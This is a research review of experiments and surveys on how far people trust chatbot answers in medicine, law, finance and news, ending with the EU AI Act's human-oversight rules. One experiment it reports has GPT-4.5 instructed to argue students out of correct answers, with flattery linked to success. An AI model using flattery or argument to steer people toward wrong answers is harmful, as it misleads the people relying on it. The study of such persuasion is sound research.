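Chatbots make mistakes often enough that regular users have chances to learn when to believe them, but users can learn only from the mistakes they notice. To find out how many they notice, researchers show people answers already checked for accuracy and ask how much they believe each one. In other experiments, researchers change one thing about an answer, such as its length or the name of its source, and measure whether belief changes.

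### Belief and accuracy on the same answers

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, recorded whether each AI answer was right, the probability the model internally assigned to it, and how likely people thought it was to be right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. In the first experiment, 122 Americans read the answers with the models' explanations and estimated the chance that each was correct. They did not see the models' probabilities, which chatbots don't normally display.

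The researchers measured discrimination by how often a right answer received a higher estimate than a wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. Participants reached 59% to 60%, while the models' internal figures reached 75% to 78%. The models' calculations therefore contained considerable information about which answers were doubtful, but very little of it reached the participants.

Participants also overestimated the accuracy of the two multiple-choice models. This over-trust comes partly from the choice of questions. The researchers spread the questions across all levels of model confidence, so the three models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly. Someone who expected more typical accuracy would have trusted the models too much on this set, but not necessarily on other questions. The choice of questions makes it harder to explain why participants were poor at telling right answers from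 wrong ones, because the set contained plenty of both.

On the multiple-choice questions, participants then gave their own answer. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model was right in 39%. They followed many wrong answers and rejected some right ones because they could not tell the two apart.

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, ran a comparable test with medical advice. They took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors reply to patients, and had GPT-3, a model older than ChatGPT, answer them. Four doctors judged whether each AI answer was accurate, and the researchers classed 56% of the answers as high in accuracy and the rest as low. They then showed 96 lay people ten questions each, with one answer per question, and didn't tell them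 who had written it.

| Who wrote the answer | Readers who called it valid | Trust, from 1 to 5 | Would follow the advice, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

The differences in the last column could be due to chance. The best evidence of over-trust is the 87% for low-accuracy answers, only eight points below the figure for accurate ones. But an answer counted as "low accuracy" even if one doctor called it accurate and the other three said "maybe", so some of these answers may have been defensible.

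The comparison with doctors is weaker evidence of over-trust than the paper's title suggests. Shekar and colleagues had doctors rate the answers without knowing their source, and found no significant difference in accuracy between the AI's answers and those on the website. Lay readers who rated the two about equally therefore agreed, on average, with the experts.

In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) gave people in the UK 18 short legal problems about traffic, planning and property. Each person read nine answers from ChatGPT-4o and nine from lawyers, and rated from 1 to 9 how much they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice. The 50 people who didn't know the sources gave the AI's advice an average of 7.23 and the lawyers' advice 6.74. A repeat with 78 new participants produced a smaller gap, 7.08 against 6.82.

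These ratings alone cannot show over-trust, because the researchers compared them with the source of the advice, not its accuracy. But the published examples show what a reader would have needed to know to judge the advice. When asked about a ticket under the "Road Traffic Offenses law", ChatGPT treated this as a real statute. The lawyer worked out that the ticket probably came under the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, which has different rules. In another example, a council had refused permission for a coloured metal fence, and ChatGPT advised complying. The lawyer pointed out that the usual rules limit a fence's height, not its colour or material, unless the property is listed or in a protected area. A reader who followed ChatGPT's advice might have given up a fence they were entitled to build.

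### Confident wording, length and argument

In their second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models rewrite their explanations and showed the new versions to another 179 people. Each version began by stating that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure of its answer, followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. Because different people saw different versions of the same answer, any difference in belief had to come from the wording or the length.

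Both the stated confidence and the length of the explanation affected how much people believed an answer. Whichever model had produced it, people believed "I am sure" most, "I am somewhat sure" less, and "I am not sure" least. They also believed answers with long explanations more than those with short ones, and answers with no explanation least. GPT-3.5's long explanations were typically 115 words and its short ones 34. The extra words did not help people spot errors. Discrimination between right and wrong answers was 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

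People reasonably give weight to each other's detailed explanations, since someone who can explain an answer at length often knows the subject. This habit fails with a language model, which can write 115 fluent words supporting a wrong answer.

If wording affects belief this strongly, a company could make its chatbot sound unsure when it is likely to be wrong. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. People's estimates of the model's accuracy were then closer to its actual accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers did not improve, because knowing an answer was doubtful didn't give them a better one, though outside an experiment they could have looked for one elsewhere.

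People probably also believe a text more when it is fluent, or easy to read, but these studies did not isolate that effect. Shekar and colleagues' readers found the AI's answers easier to understand than the doctors', rating them about 4.5 out of 5 against 3.97. The doctors had typed some of their replies in clipped sentences with spelling mistakes. That may be why readers liked the AI's answers more, but testing this properly would require the same medical content in a clear version and a clumsy one. In finance, Takayanagi and colleagues tested the effect of manner more directly and found that people trusted an extroverted AI adviser more, although its advice was worse.

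A conversation is more persuasive than a bare answer. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this with 420 American psychology students in the third of four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* The students first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic. Some then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. Others saw only a one-line message naming that answer. On the last question, the AI always supported the wrong answer, and the student had always answered correctly and felt about 95% sure. After a conversation, 42% of students gave up their right answer, compared with 17% after the one-line message.

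Ordinary chatbots aren't instructed to mislead, so the 42% figure doesn't estimate how often people abandon correct beliefs in daily use. The comparison with the one-line message is more informative, because the AI was equally wrong in both cases. Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with success, but they did not vary it experimentally.

### The loss of "I don't know"

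*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants were asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any question. The researchers picked details that people seldom write about online, and used a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that almost always answered these questions wrong.

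In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the questions, while people who could ask the AI declined 6%. In a later experiment, confidence averaged 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it. But accuracy fell from 28% without AI to 10% with it.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that consulting the tool can't be sensible delegation, because it was so unreliable. But participants had little reason to expect it to fail on nearly every question. Someone who assumed it was about as good on films as chatbots are on most subjects would have been right to consult it, and accuracy fell because of the questions the researchers chose. GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered the same questions correctly, although all three failed on the hardest. More generally, participants treated a plausible answer as a reason to be sure about details that few of them could remember.

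Money made people somewhat more careful in one experiment, where they gained ten cents for a right answer and lost ten cents for a wrong one, with a reminder before each question. They asked the AI for help with an average of 4.53 of the six questions, compared with 5.27 without the incentive, and their accuracy with AI available rose from 11% to 16%. They also declined to answer 8% of the questions instead of 2%. People without AI declined 41% under the same stakes, so the incentive removed only a small part of the difference between the two groups.

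The advice had this effect even when people did not seek it. When the AI's answer appeared on the screen automatically, as AI summaries do above search results, participants with no money at stake declined to answer 1% of the questions, compared with 35% without AI.

### Labels and warnings

Schneiders and colleagues told half of the people in their first experiment whether each answer came from an AI or a lawyer. In this group the AI's lead disappeared, with average ratings of 7.42 for its advice and 7.30 for the lawyers'. Most of the change came from the lawyers' advice, which averaged 6.74 among people who didn't know the source. People who knew the source rated the AI's advice no lower than those who didn't.

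Shekar and colleagues attached labels at random, so an AI's answer might be labelled "Doctor", "AI" or "Doctor assisted by AI". The labels generally had little effect on the 100 participants, but people trusted accurate AI answers more when they believed a doctor had written them. For inaccurate AI answers, the label made no detectable difference. Labelling answers as AI may therefore have reduced trust in the accurate ones without protecting anyone from the inaccurate ones, although a larger sample might have revealed a small protective effect.

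Disclaimers are more specific than labels, since they warn that an answer may be wrong or is no substitute for professional advice. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) asked 52 people to rate short passages on finance, medicine and AI. The passages had either no disclaimer or one in small type, in bold type or in a banner at the top. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the disclaimer's influence on them at 3.23 for small type, 3.40 for bold and 3.26 for the banner. These differences could be chance. People also rated its influence at 3.12 when there was no disclaimer. A missing disclaimer cannot have influenced anyone, so these ratings are very weak evidence of what disclaimers do.

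Some of Todkar's participants said that a warning made the AI seem honest about its limits, which raised their confidence in it. If that reaction is common, disclaimers could increase over-trust. The evidence so far is a few remarks from a small and mostly highly educated group.

A warning that explains how a system fails may work better than a general one. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, showed 418 UK adults the results of an AI image classifier that checks pictures of skin for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Each person received one of five introductions. The fullest explained that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could change the AI's result a great deal, even though the skin was the same. Compared with an introduction without examples, this warning changed how closely people's ratings of individual results matched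 the AI's performance, but only on some measures. Examples of confident or unconfident results made little difference.

Participants in the same study rated each result for trust, trustworthiness and probable accuracy, and the three ratings were almost interchangeable, with correlations from 0.87 to 0.93. When people judge a single result, then, trusting it seems to mean little more than thinking it is right. In polls about AI in general, "trust" can also include privacy and accountability.

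### Learning from mistakes

People can lower their trust in an AI after seeing it make a mistake, but how much depends on more than its error rate. *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 364 people watched an AI check 14 pictures for security risks or for content harmful to children. For most participants, the AI made one mistake, flagging something harmless as dangerous. The researchers varied how serious the mistake was and whether it came first, last or at a random point.

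Trust averaged 2.72 out of 5 when a serious mistake came last and 3.35 when a minor one did, although the AI was right on 13 of the 14 pictures in both cases. One participant wrote that it "'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one". It is reasonable to trust a system less because its errors are serious. It is harder to defend letting the order of the errors affect trust, but the evidence that order alone has an effect is weaker. The effect of order was only just statistically significant among people who saw a mistake, and the clear differences between individual groups all came from the military version.

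Participants in Freel and colleagues' study could see for themselves that a picture was harmless, but chatbot users usually have to be told that an answer was wrong. Jones and colleagues tested how much that feedback matters. They varied how often the AI was right over four conversations, told only some students the correct answer after each one, and then measured how many students sided with the AI in a fifth. The AI was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn, and in the fifth conversation it always argued against the student's own answer.

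| Last question | Correct answers revealed? | Sided with an AI that had always been right | Sided with an AI that had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student unsure, AI right half the time | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Student unsure, AI right half the time | No | 90% | 89% |
| Student sure and right, AI wrong | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Student sure and right, AI wrong | No | 38% | 48% |

Students who learned the correct answers relied far less on an AI with a bad record. Those who did not learn them sided with it about as often as with an AI that had always been right, and the ten-point difference in the last row could be due to chance. The 61% in the first row may also partly reflect chance, because these students were so unsure that the researchers expected about 40% to switch by chance alone.

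Students also followed the AI's advice from the first conversation and became warier only when they learned that it had been wrong. Jones and colleagues had predicted that they would distrust the AI until it proved itself.

Feedback confirming that an AI had always been right made students more likely to accept its first mistake. Among students who began with a correct answer they felt sure of, 67% switched to the AI's wrong answer when they had seen its perfect record confirmed, compared with 38% when they had not. Their trust had been well founded until then. As chatbots become more accurate, users may likewise encounter fewer errors but be less ready to catch them.

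Learning that an AI is reliable overall is also different from spotting its errors. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, students accepted the AI's mistakes at least as readily as its corrections. Across all three kinds of record, 76% switched to the AI's answer when it was right and 82% when it was wrong. On Schemmer and colleagues' measures, that is a relative AI reliance of 0.76 and a relative self-reliance of 0.18.

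Students did better on subjects where they felt confident. In the first conversation, which was always about a question the student had answered confidently, the AI persuaded 84% of those who disagreed with it when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. The analysis was exploratory, but the result makes sense because people who know something about a subject can check an argument against what they know.

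Students who never learned the correct answers had some idea that the AI was unreliable. On a scale from 1 to 7 for how often it had been wrong, they gave the always-wrong AI 4.0 and the always-right AI 3.0, but they followed both equally often. Surveys cannot detect this gap between trust and reliance.

Experience without feedback didn't help Ventura and colleagues' participants either. Each judged 15 skin pictures without being told the true diagnoses, and their ratings didn't match the AI's performance any better as they went on. The set of pictures people saw explained about 30% of the variation in how closely their ratings matched its performance. The match would also vary between sets if everyone guessed 72% every time, because 72% is closer to the truth for some sets than for others, so the 30% may not mean that people noticed how good the results were. The sets explained only 6% to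 7% of the variation in the ratings themselves.

### Why people reject right answers

Confidence in one's own answer is the simplest cause of under-reliance. In Jones and colleagues' first two experiments, every extra ten points of confidence lowered the odds that a student would switch to the AI's answer, by about 11% in one and 24% in the other. Confident people are therefore less likely to abandon a right answer, but also less likely to correct a wrong one. Confidence may help explain the severe under-reliance that Schemmer and colleagues found with hotel reviews, where participants had already committed to an answer.

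Past mistakes also lead people to reject right answers. After students in the first experiment learned that the AI had been wrong four times in a row, 39% refused its fifth answer, although that answer was right half the time. Their inference was sensible given the record they had. Someone who saw a chatbot invent a court case in 2023 and has avoided chatbots since may be making the same inference from an outdated record.

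Psychologists studied such reactions before chatbots existed. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) described "algorithm aversion", in which people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts, some of them wrong, became less willing to rely on it than on a human forecaster, even when the model was more accurate. Logg and colleagues (2019) found that people gave the same advice more weight if they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person, an effect called "algorithm appreciation". According to a summary by Schneiders and colleagues, this held for numerical estimates, forecasts and judgements of romantic attraction.

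The two findings are compatible if people trust an algorithm at first and lose that trust after seeing it make errors. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had seen the errors, while Logg and colleagues' had generally not seen the algorithm perform. Jones and colleagues' results partly fit this account. Reliance began high and fell only with evidence of mistakes, but students who were unsure of the answer still sided with the AI more often than chance, even after learning that it had made four errors in a row. Unlike a forecasting model that gives only a number, a chatbot can make a new argument each time.

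In their fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues compared GPT-4.5 with human advisers. Students followed the AI 83% of the time and the humans 65%, and a good record helped the AI more than it helped the humans. This resembles algorithm appreciation, but the AI may simply have argued better.

Some people distrust AI before they have seen any particular answer. Nikolova and Angrisani (2025), in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, randomly assigned 1,491 US adults in spring 2024 to read about advances either in AI or in other sciences. Each person read three passages, on language, medicine and romantic relationships, and rated their trust in each advance. Trust in the AI advance was lower in all three areas, by 0.75 of a standard deviation for language, 0.23 for medicine and 1.22 for relationships. If the ratings followed a bell-shaped distribution, the average person in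 the AI group would rank at about the 41st percentile of the other group for trust in the medical advance, and at about the 11th for the relationship advance.

The two groups read about very different things, so the lower trust in AI is not necessarily under-trust. For relationships, one passage described chatbot companions and the other described the brain chemistry of love. People may reasonably have more faith in a finding about hormones than in a romance with a program. The gap in trust was smallest for the medical passages, which were more alike: one described an AI that detects cervical cancer and the other an experimental treatment for ovarian cancer. Nikolova and Angrisani did not measure whether any of the advances deserved trust, so their experiment shows that people are wary of AI but not how much of that wariness is mistaken.

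One German respondent to Kieslich and colleagues' survey on legal AI said they would never use it in a dispute because it is sometimes unreliable. That standard would also rule out every lawyer. Someone who refuses AI for this reason avoids its mistakes but also misses any correct answers it could have given.

People can be wary of AI in general and still readily believe particular answers. Nikolova and Angrisani asked people to judge an innovation, much as pollsters do, while Shekar and Schneiders and their colleagues showed people a finished answer to a concrete question. People judging an innovation have only AI's reputation to go on, while those shown an answer have a clear, relevant text in front of them. This difference probably explains much of why people are sceptical in polls but trusting in experiments, though none of these researchers asked the same people both kinds of question.

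People can also under-rely on AI without distrusting it. In Bean and colleagues' medical experiment, participants dropped the chatbot's correct diagnoses because they couldn't tell them from its bad suggestions.

### Where users can check an answer

The experiments suggest that whether people learn to trust a chatbot appropriately depends mostly on whether they know enough to test an answer and whether they soon find out if it was wrong. Both conditions differ between medicine, law, finance and news. No single experiment has yet measured their effect across all four, so the entries in the table are inferences from how each domain works.

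| Domain | Can a user check the answer? | When does a mistake show? |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Seldom, without an examination or a test | After days or years, and many illnesses clear up whatever the advice |
| Law | Seldom, without legal training | When a court or opponent responds, or never |
| Finance | Easily for a savings rate, hardly at all for a pension plan | At once for a rate, after decades for a pension |
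| News | Usually, by opening the original report | Often within hours or days |

Feedback in medicine can be misleading as well as slow. A sore throat usually gets better by itself, so a chatbot's poor advice about one will often seem to have worked. If that happens several times, the person may trust the chatbot with a symptom that does need a doctor. Jones and colleagues make a related argument, which they did not test, about advice on money, diet and careers, where results come late and depend on much else besides the advice.

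In law, people may never discover that an answer was wrong. An airline passenger wrongly told that they have no claim will not make one, so nothing will correct the mistake. Few people seem to check answers before acting on them. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026), a study of Reddit users who had consulted AI about legal problems, found that most did not mention checking. A minority compared several AI models or asked other users. Some others may have checked without saying so, and people who post on Reddit are not typical of everyone with a legal problem.

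Of the four fields, finance varies most in how soon people discover an error. A saver who gets a wrong interest rate will discover it on the bank's website, and can learn not to ask a chatbot for current rates. Someone who follows poor advice on retirement saving may not discover it for 30 years, and even then could blame the markets. Experiments on finance are scarce. Todkar's participants trusted passages about finance slightly less than passages about medicine (3.85 against 4.15 out of 5), but he didn't compare those ratings with the passages' accuracy.

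Of the four fields, news should be the easiest in which to learn when a chatbot is wrong, at least for readers who check, because the original report is often easy to find and later coverage exposes many errors. None of these experiments used news questions, so it is unknown whether people can tell right answers from wrong ones about news any better than the 59% to 60% that Steyvers and colleagues measured on exam and trivia questions.

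## What people do with AI answers outside the laboratory

In most of these experiments, participants saw an AI's answer whether or not they would have asked for one, and a wrong choice had little consequence for them. In daily life, people decide for themselves whether to ask a chatbot, check its answer and act on it. Surveys provide little evidence on whether trust predicts what users do with an answer, but many users clearly act on AI answers without strongly trusting them.

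### Skipping the doctor

Gallup surveyed 5,660 US adults between 27 October and 22 December 2025 with West Health, a group of non-profits that works on health care costs. Raynes and Maese report in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* that 25% had used AI for health information or advice. Of those who had used it this way in the past 30 days, 33% trusted the information, 34% distrusted it and 33% neither trusted nor distrusted it. Only 4% strongly trusted its accuracy. Yet 14% said it had led them to skip a visit to a doctor or other provider in those 30 days.

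Since 14% skipped a visit and only 4% strongly trusted the information, at least ten in every 14 people who skipped one did so without strong trust. But all of the 14% could belong to the 33% who trusted the information, so the figures don't show that anyone skipped a visit because of information they distrusted. To check, Gallup would have to compare how often people who trusted the information and people who distrusted it skipped visits.

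Raynes and Maese project the 14% to about 14 million American adults, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the survey. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) puts the 25% who had ever used AI for health at about 66 million adults. Even if all of them had used it in the past 30 days, 14% of them would be only about nine million. Reaching 14 million would require 100 million recent users. Gallup may have counted recent users more broadly, perhaps by including people who read the AI summaries above search results, but neither source explains the difference.

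The projection also depends on people knowing what they would have done without AI. A skipped visit is not necessarily a mistake. ChatGPT Health often recommended too much care for mild cases, so people it advises to stay home may well be right to do so. But it also understated the urgency of an asthma attack, so some skipped visits could be dangerous.

Among recent users, 22% said AI had helped them identify a problem earlier, 19% said it had helped them avoid unnecessary tests or procedures, and 11% said it had recommended something they believed was unsafe. These figures depend on users' own judgement. Someone who recently skipped a visit they needed may not know it yet, and could even count it as an unnecessary procedure avoided.

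### Acting without checking

KFF (2026) polled 1,343 US adults between 24 February and 2 March 2026. Among those who had used AI for their physical health in the past year, 69% had at least a fair amount of trust in it for health information, compared with 18% of those who had not. The 69% is much higher than Gallup's 33%, but "a fair amount" could include many people who would choose Gallup's middle option, and Gallup's trusting and neutral groups add up to 66%.

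Of people who had used AI for their physical health, 58% later followed up with a doctor or other provider. Of those who had used it for their mental health, 42% followed up with a professional. Many of the rest had only looked up general information or asked what a test result meant, so the lack of a follow-up does not necessarily mean that a chatbot replaced a visit. But 16% of all adults, more than half of those who had used AI for physical health, had used it to help decide whether to seek care.

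Morning Consult, a polling company, surveyed 1,501 US adults online from 27 to 30 May 2026. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports that about a quarter had acted on an AI answer in the past week without checking it elsewhere. Only 16% trusted AI "a lot" to provide accurate information. The answers people acted on could have been about any subject, from a recipe to a drug.

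| Survey | Used AI for health | Stated trust | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Health and Gallup, October–December 2025 | 25% of adults, ever | 33% of recent users trust it, 4% strongly | 14% of recent users skipped a visit because of it |
| KFF, February–March 2026 | 32% of adults, in the past year | 69% of users for physical health have at least a fair amount | 42% of those users did not follow up with a provider |
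| Morning Consult, May 2026 | 28% of adults, in the past week | 16% of adults trust AI "a lot" | About a quarter of adults acted on an answer unchecked in the past week |

Washington AI Network says that fewer than a third of users consistently check answers, but it seems to have misread its own poll. The 15% who always check and the 18% who mostly do are shares of all Americans, about a third of whom have never used a chatbot. Among Americans who have used one, about half always or mostly check.

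Among the 18% of Americans who use AI several times a day, 58% had acted on an AI answer in the past week without checking it. The implied figure for everyone else is roughly 19%. But heavy users receive far more answers, so they may be no less careful with each one. Among daily users, 34% said they always check, compared with about 22% of everyone who has used a chatbot.

### Self-reports and usage logs

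These surveys' estimates of how many people use AI for health differ widely. Morning Consult's figure for use in a single week is higher than Gallup's for people who had ever used it, and almost as high as KFF's for use in a year. Use was growing, but hardly fast enough to explain this. Morning Consult surveyed people only online, where it probably found more AI users, while Gallup and KFF also reached people by post or telephone.

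OpenAI found from its logs that about one in four of ChatGPT's regular users worldwide asks about health in a given week, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *40 million Americans use ChatGPT for healthcare*. Morning Consult's 28% of all adults equals about 42% of those who have ever used a chatbot. Americans may ask about health more than other people do, and some use other chatbots, but the gap is another reason to suspect that the poll overstates weekly use.

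OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that seven in ten health conversations with ChatGPT take place outside normal clinic hours. The share would be nearly the same if people asked at random times while awake, because a clinic open from nine to five on weekdays is closed for 72 of the 112 hours that a typical person is awake each week, or 64%. The figure is therefore little evidence that people turn to ChatGPT because they can't reach a doctor.

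Many health questions in chat logs also have little to do with a decision about the user's own care. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) classified real ChatGPT conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Between 5.4% and 11.6% were about health, depending on the country, and only 46% to 64% of those concerned the user's own health. General information was the most common subject in all four countries.

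People seem to underestimate how often they ask AI to decide for them. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, asked 52 Americans how they used chatbots, then had an AI model classify 140,834 messages from their ChatGPT or Claude histories. The study focused on personal questions, such as whether to leave a job. Participants had asked for a judgement or a decision, rather than help in reaching their own, more often than they reported, and many were unhappy when they saw the results. They may not be typical, because the study recruited people who already used AI for personal matters, and only 52 of the 932 who began the survey finished the study.

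Checking is harder to see in chat logs because it can happen outside the chat. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) examined 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. The share of conversations in which users checked facts was 3.7 percentage points lower when Claude had produced a document, code or another finished product. A polished result may discourage questions, but users may also have tested the code or shown the document to a colleague. Similarly, researchers can't tell from a chat whether someone who asked about a medicine then phoned a pharmacist or took the pills without checking.

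### Invented cases in court

Court decisions show that some people rely on AI for legal documents without checking its work. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, maintains a public database of decisions about AI-invented material, mostly citations of cases that don't exist. It contained about 712 cases at the end of 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 on 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

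Nadia Hicks (2026) writes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve lawyers. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries on 12 October, of which 885 (59%) involved self-represented people and 587 (39%) lawyers. Lawyers have the training and a professional duty to check their citations, so lack of knowledge cannot be the only cause. Decision-makers also appear in the database. In April 2026, a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because the award relied on authorities that did not exist.

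Before a case enters the database, someone has to file a document with invented material, an opponent or judge has to notice, and the court has to discuss it in a decision. Charlotin then has to find that decision through referrals, searches and automated tools. He generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that a party relied on invented material, although he makes exceptions for some decisions where AI use was only alleged. The database therefore leaves out inventions that nobody noticed and those that lawyers quietly withdrew. It also includes cases that ended in a warning, so it is not a list of punishments.

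The count can't be converted into an error rate, because nobody knows how many court documents people have written with AI. The 2,334 bad ones would be nearly 12% of 20,000 documents, but only about 0.01% of 20 million. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are many cases, "all things considered". The same problem prevents comparisons between AI tools. ChatGPT is the tool most often named in the American lawyers' cases, but it is very widely used, and in about four-fifths of those cases the tool is unidentified or only implied.

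It is also unclear whether the problem is shrinking. The database has 462 cases from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second, 376 from the third and 117 from the unfinished fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), written before the third quarter, found that the number of filings with invented citations was growing steadily and that error rates had not fallen consistently from one GPT model to the next.

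Part of the decline may come from delays in finding cases. Adding the 1,390 cases from 2026 to the 712 known at the end of 2025 gives 2,102, about 230 short of the November total. Most of those 230 must be older decisions that Charlotin found after 2025, and he will probably find more from recent months. Courts also rule weeks or months after a document is filed, so the latest figures partly reflect older models.

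### Lawsuits written with AI

*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) studied reliance on AI in a known total of about 2.8 million civil cases filed in US federal courts between the 2008 and 2025 financial years. The share brought by people without a lawyer rose from 11.3% before ChatGPT's release to 16.9% afterwards. The share had been nearly flat before the release, and the rise accelerated over time, as one would expect if more people were gradually learning to use AI. But the timing alone does not prove that AI caused the rise.

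He then looked for signs of AI writing in complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, focusing on two categories of case where self-representation had grown sharply. After adjusting for the share of older complaints that the same test would flag, he estimated that 13.9% of those written without a court's standard form showed signs of AI. These complaints cited more legal authorities than the others, but courts dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the rest, and the plaintiffs who filed them were no more likely to win.

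AI may have helped people with weak claims to sue when they would otherwise have given up, rather than making the complaints themselves worse. The flagged complaints did come disproportionately from first-time filers, which fits this explanation. Some of the other complaints probably involved AI that the test missed, which would make the comparison less reliable. Still, the result doesn't support the hope that a more professional-looking complaint improves a person's chances.

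AI has helped some people win legal claims. *The student who used AI to win his claim against energy giant* (Rose, 2026) describes an Oxford doctoral student with no legal training who used AI to bring a successful claim against the supplier SSE, which had tried to charge him for a defunct electricity meter. Journalists are more likely to hear about a victory like this than about a tenant who dropped a good claim on a chatbot's advice, while Charlotin's database collects only failures. *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"* (Jones, 2026) reports on a review that found AI in the justice system is judged on efficiency, not on whether it helps people deal with their legal problems.

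### Money and taxes

In the Morning Consult poll, 21% of American adults said they had asked a chatbot about money or taxes in the past week, even though Gallup had found low confidence in AI's financial expertise. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) found from usage logs that tax-related requests to Claude surged just before the American filing deadline on 15 April.

Harm from these answers is harder to trace than an invented legal case, because a tax penalty notice does not record whether a chatbot supplied the wrong figure. Like Charlotin's database, any list of complaints or losses would also leave out people whom AI had helped and those who never discovered a mistake.

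### Why people use what they do not fully trust

In KFF's poll, the most common major reason for using AI for health was wanting quick information or support (65% of those who had used it), followed by looking something up before deciding whether to see a health care provider (41%) and feeling more comfortable researching in private (36%). Only 18% said a major reason was that they considered AI's information as reliable as a provider's, though 65% gave this as at least a minor reason.

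About one in five in the same group said a major reason they used AI was that they couldn't afford a provider, and almost as many said they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment. In the West Health-Gallup survey, 32% of recent users with household incomes below $24,000 had used AI because they couldn't pay for a visit, compared with 2% of those with incomes of $180,000 or more.

Others use AI alongside a professional. In the same survey, 59% of recent users said they used it because they liked to do their own research before seeing a doctor, and 56% because they liked to do so afterwards. They don't need to trust the answer much, since the doctor can correct it. People also use AI despite worries about things other than accuracy. KFF found that 65% of those who had entered personal medical information into an AI tool were concerned about the privacy of that information.

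Using AI without much trust is therefore often sensible. Whether to act on an answer without checking it depends on the stakes as well as on the AI's accuracy. If a check would reliably catch a mistake, it is worth making when

(1 − *p*) × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the answer is right, *L* is the loss from acting on a wrong one, and *c* is the cost of checking.

People can reasonably act on one AI answer without checking it, yet check a more accurate one, if a mistake in the second would cost much more. Suppose a chatbot has an 80% chance of being right about a substitute for an ingredient, and a mistake would ruin a £5 dinner. The expected loss is £1, so a check that takes £2 worth of someone's time is not worthwhile. Now suppose it has a 98% chance of being right about a court deadline, and missing the deadline would cost £5,000. The expected loss is £100, so the person should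 spend £2 worth of time phoning the court. The call would be worth making unless the answer had at least a 99.96% chance of being right.

When checking means paying for a doctor or lawyer, the cost, *c*, may be more than the person can afford. Acting on the chatbot's answer is then reasonable if it is better than what they would otherwise have used, usually a search engine or a relative. But in the Oxford medical experiment, people using 2024 chatbots chose the right action no more often than people using their usual sources. Newer models may do better.

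The formula is also hardest to apply where it matters most. People can seldom tell which of a chatbot's answers are doubtful, so they don't know *p*. They can at least judge how bad a mistake would be when they ask about a recipe or a court deadline, but not when they ask whether a headache is serious.

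## What this means for human oversight

People using a chatbot on their own can rarely tell which of its answers are doubtful, so organisations that use AI for serious decisions often have a qualified person check its output first. The check works only if that person rejects the wrong answers and keeps the right ones. Anna, the imaginary reviewer who accepted an AI's answers at random, did worse than if she had accepted them all.

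### Where the rules rely on a reviewer

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. These include systems for hiring, education, policing, migration, the courts and access to essential services, as well as safety-related AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the law names explicitly.

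These duties do not apply yet. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, in 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. Even then, they will not cover someone at home who asks a chatbot about a rash, because the Act's duties for users of AI exclude personal, non-professional use.

People can know about a bias and still be swayed by it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) warn in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that suppliers may treat the rule as a duty to print a notice. They argue that courts should read it as requiring measures that make the bias less likely. But suppliers control only the design and instructions, while the hospital or agency using the system controls the reviewers' workload, time and training. A breach would also be hard to prove, because one bad decision does not establish a bias, and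 some fields, such as court judgments, have no independent right answer to compare decisions with.

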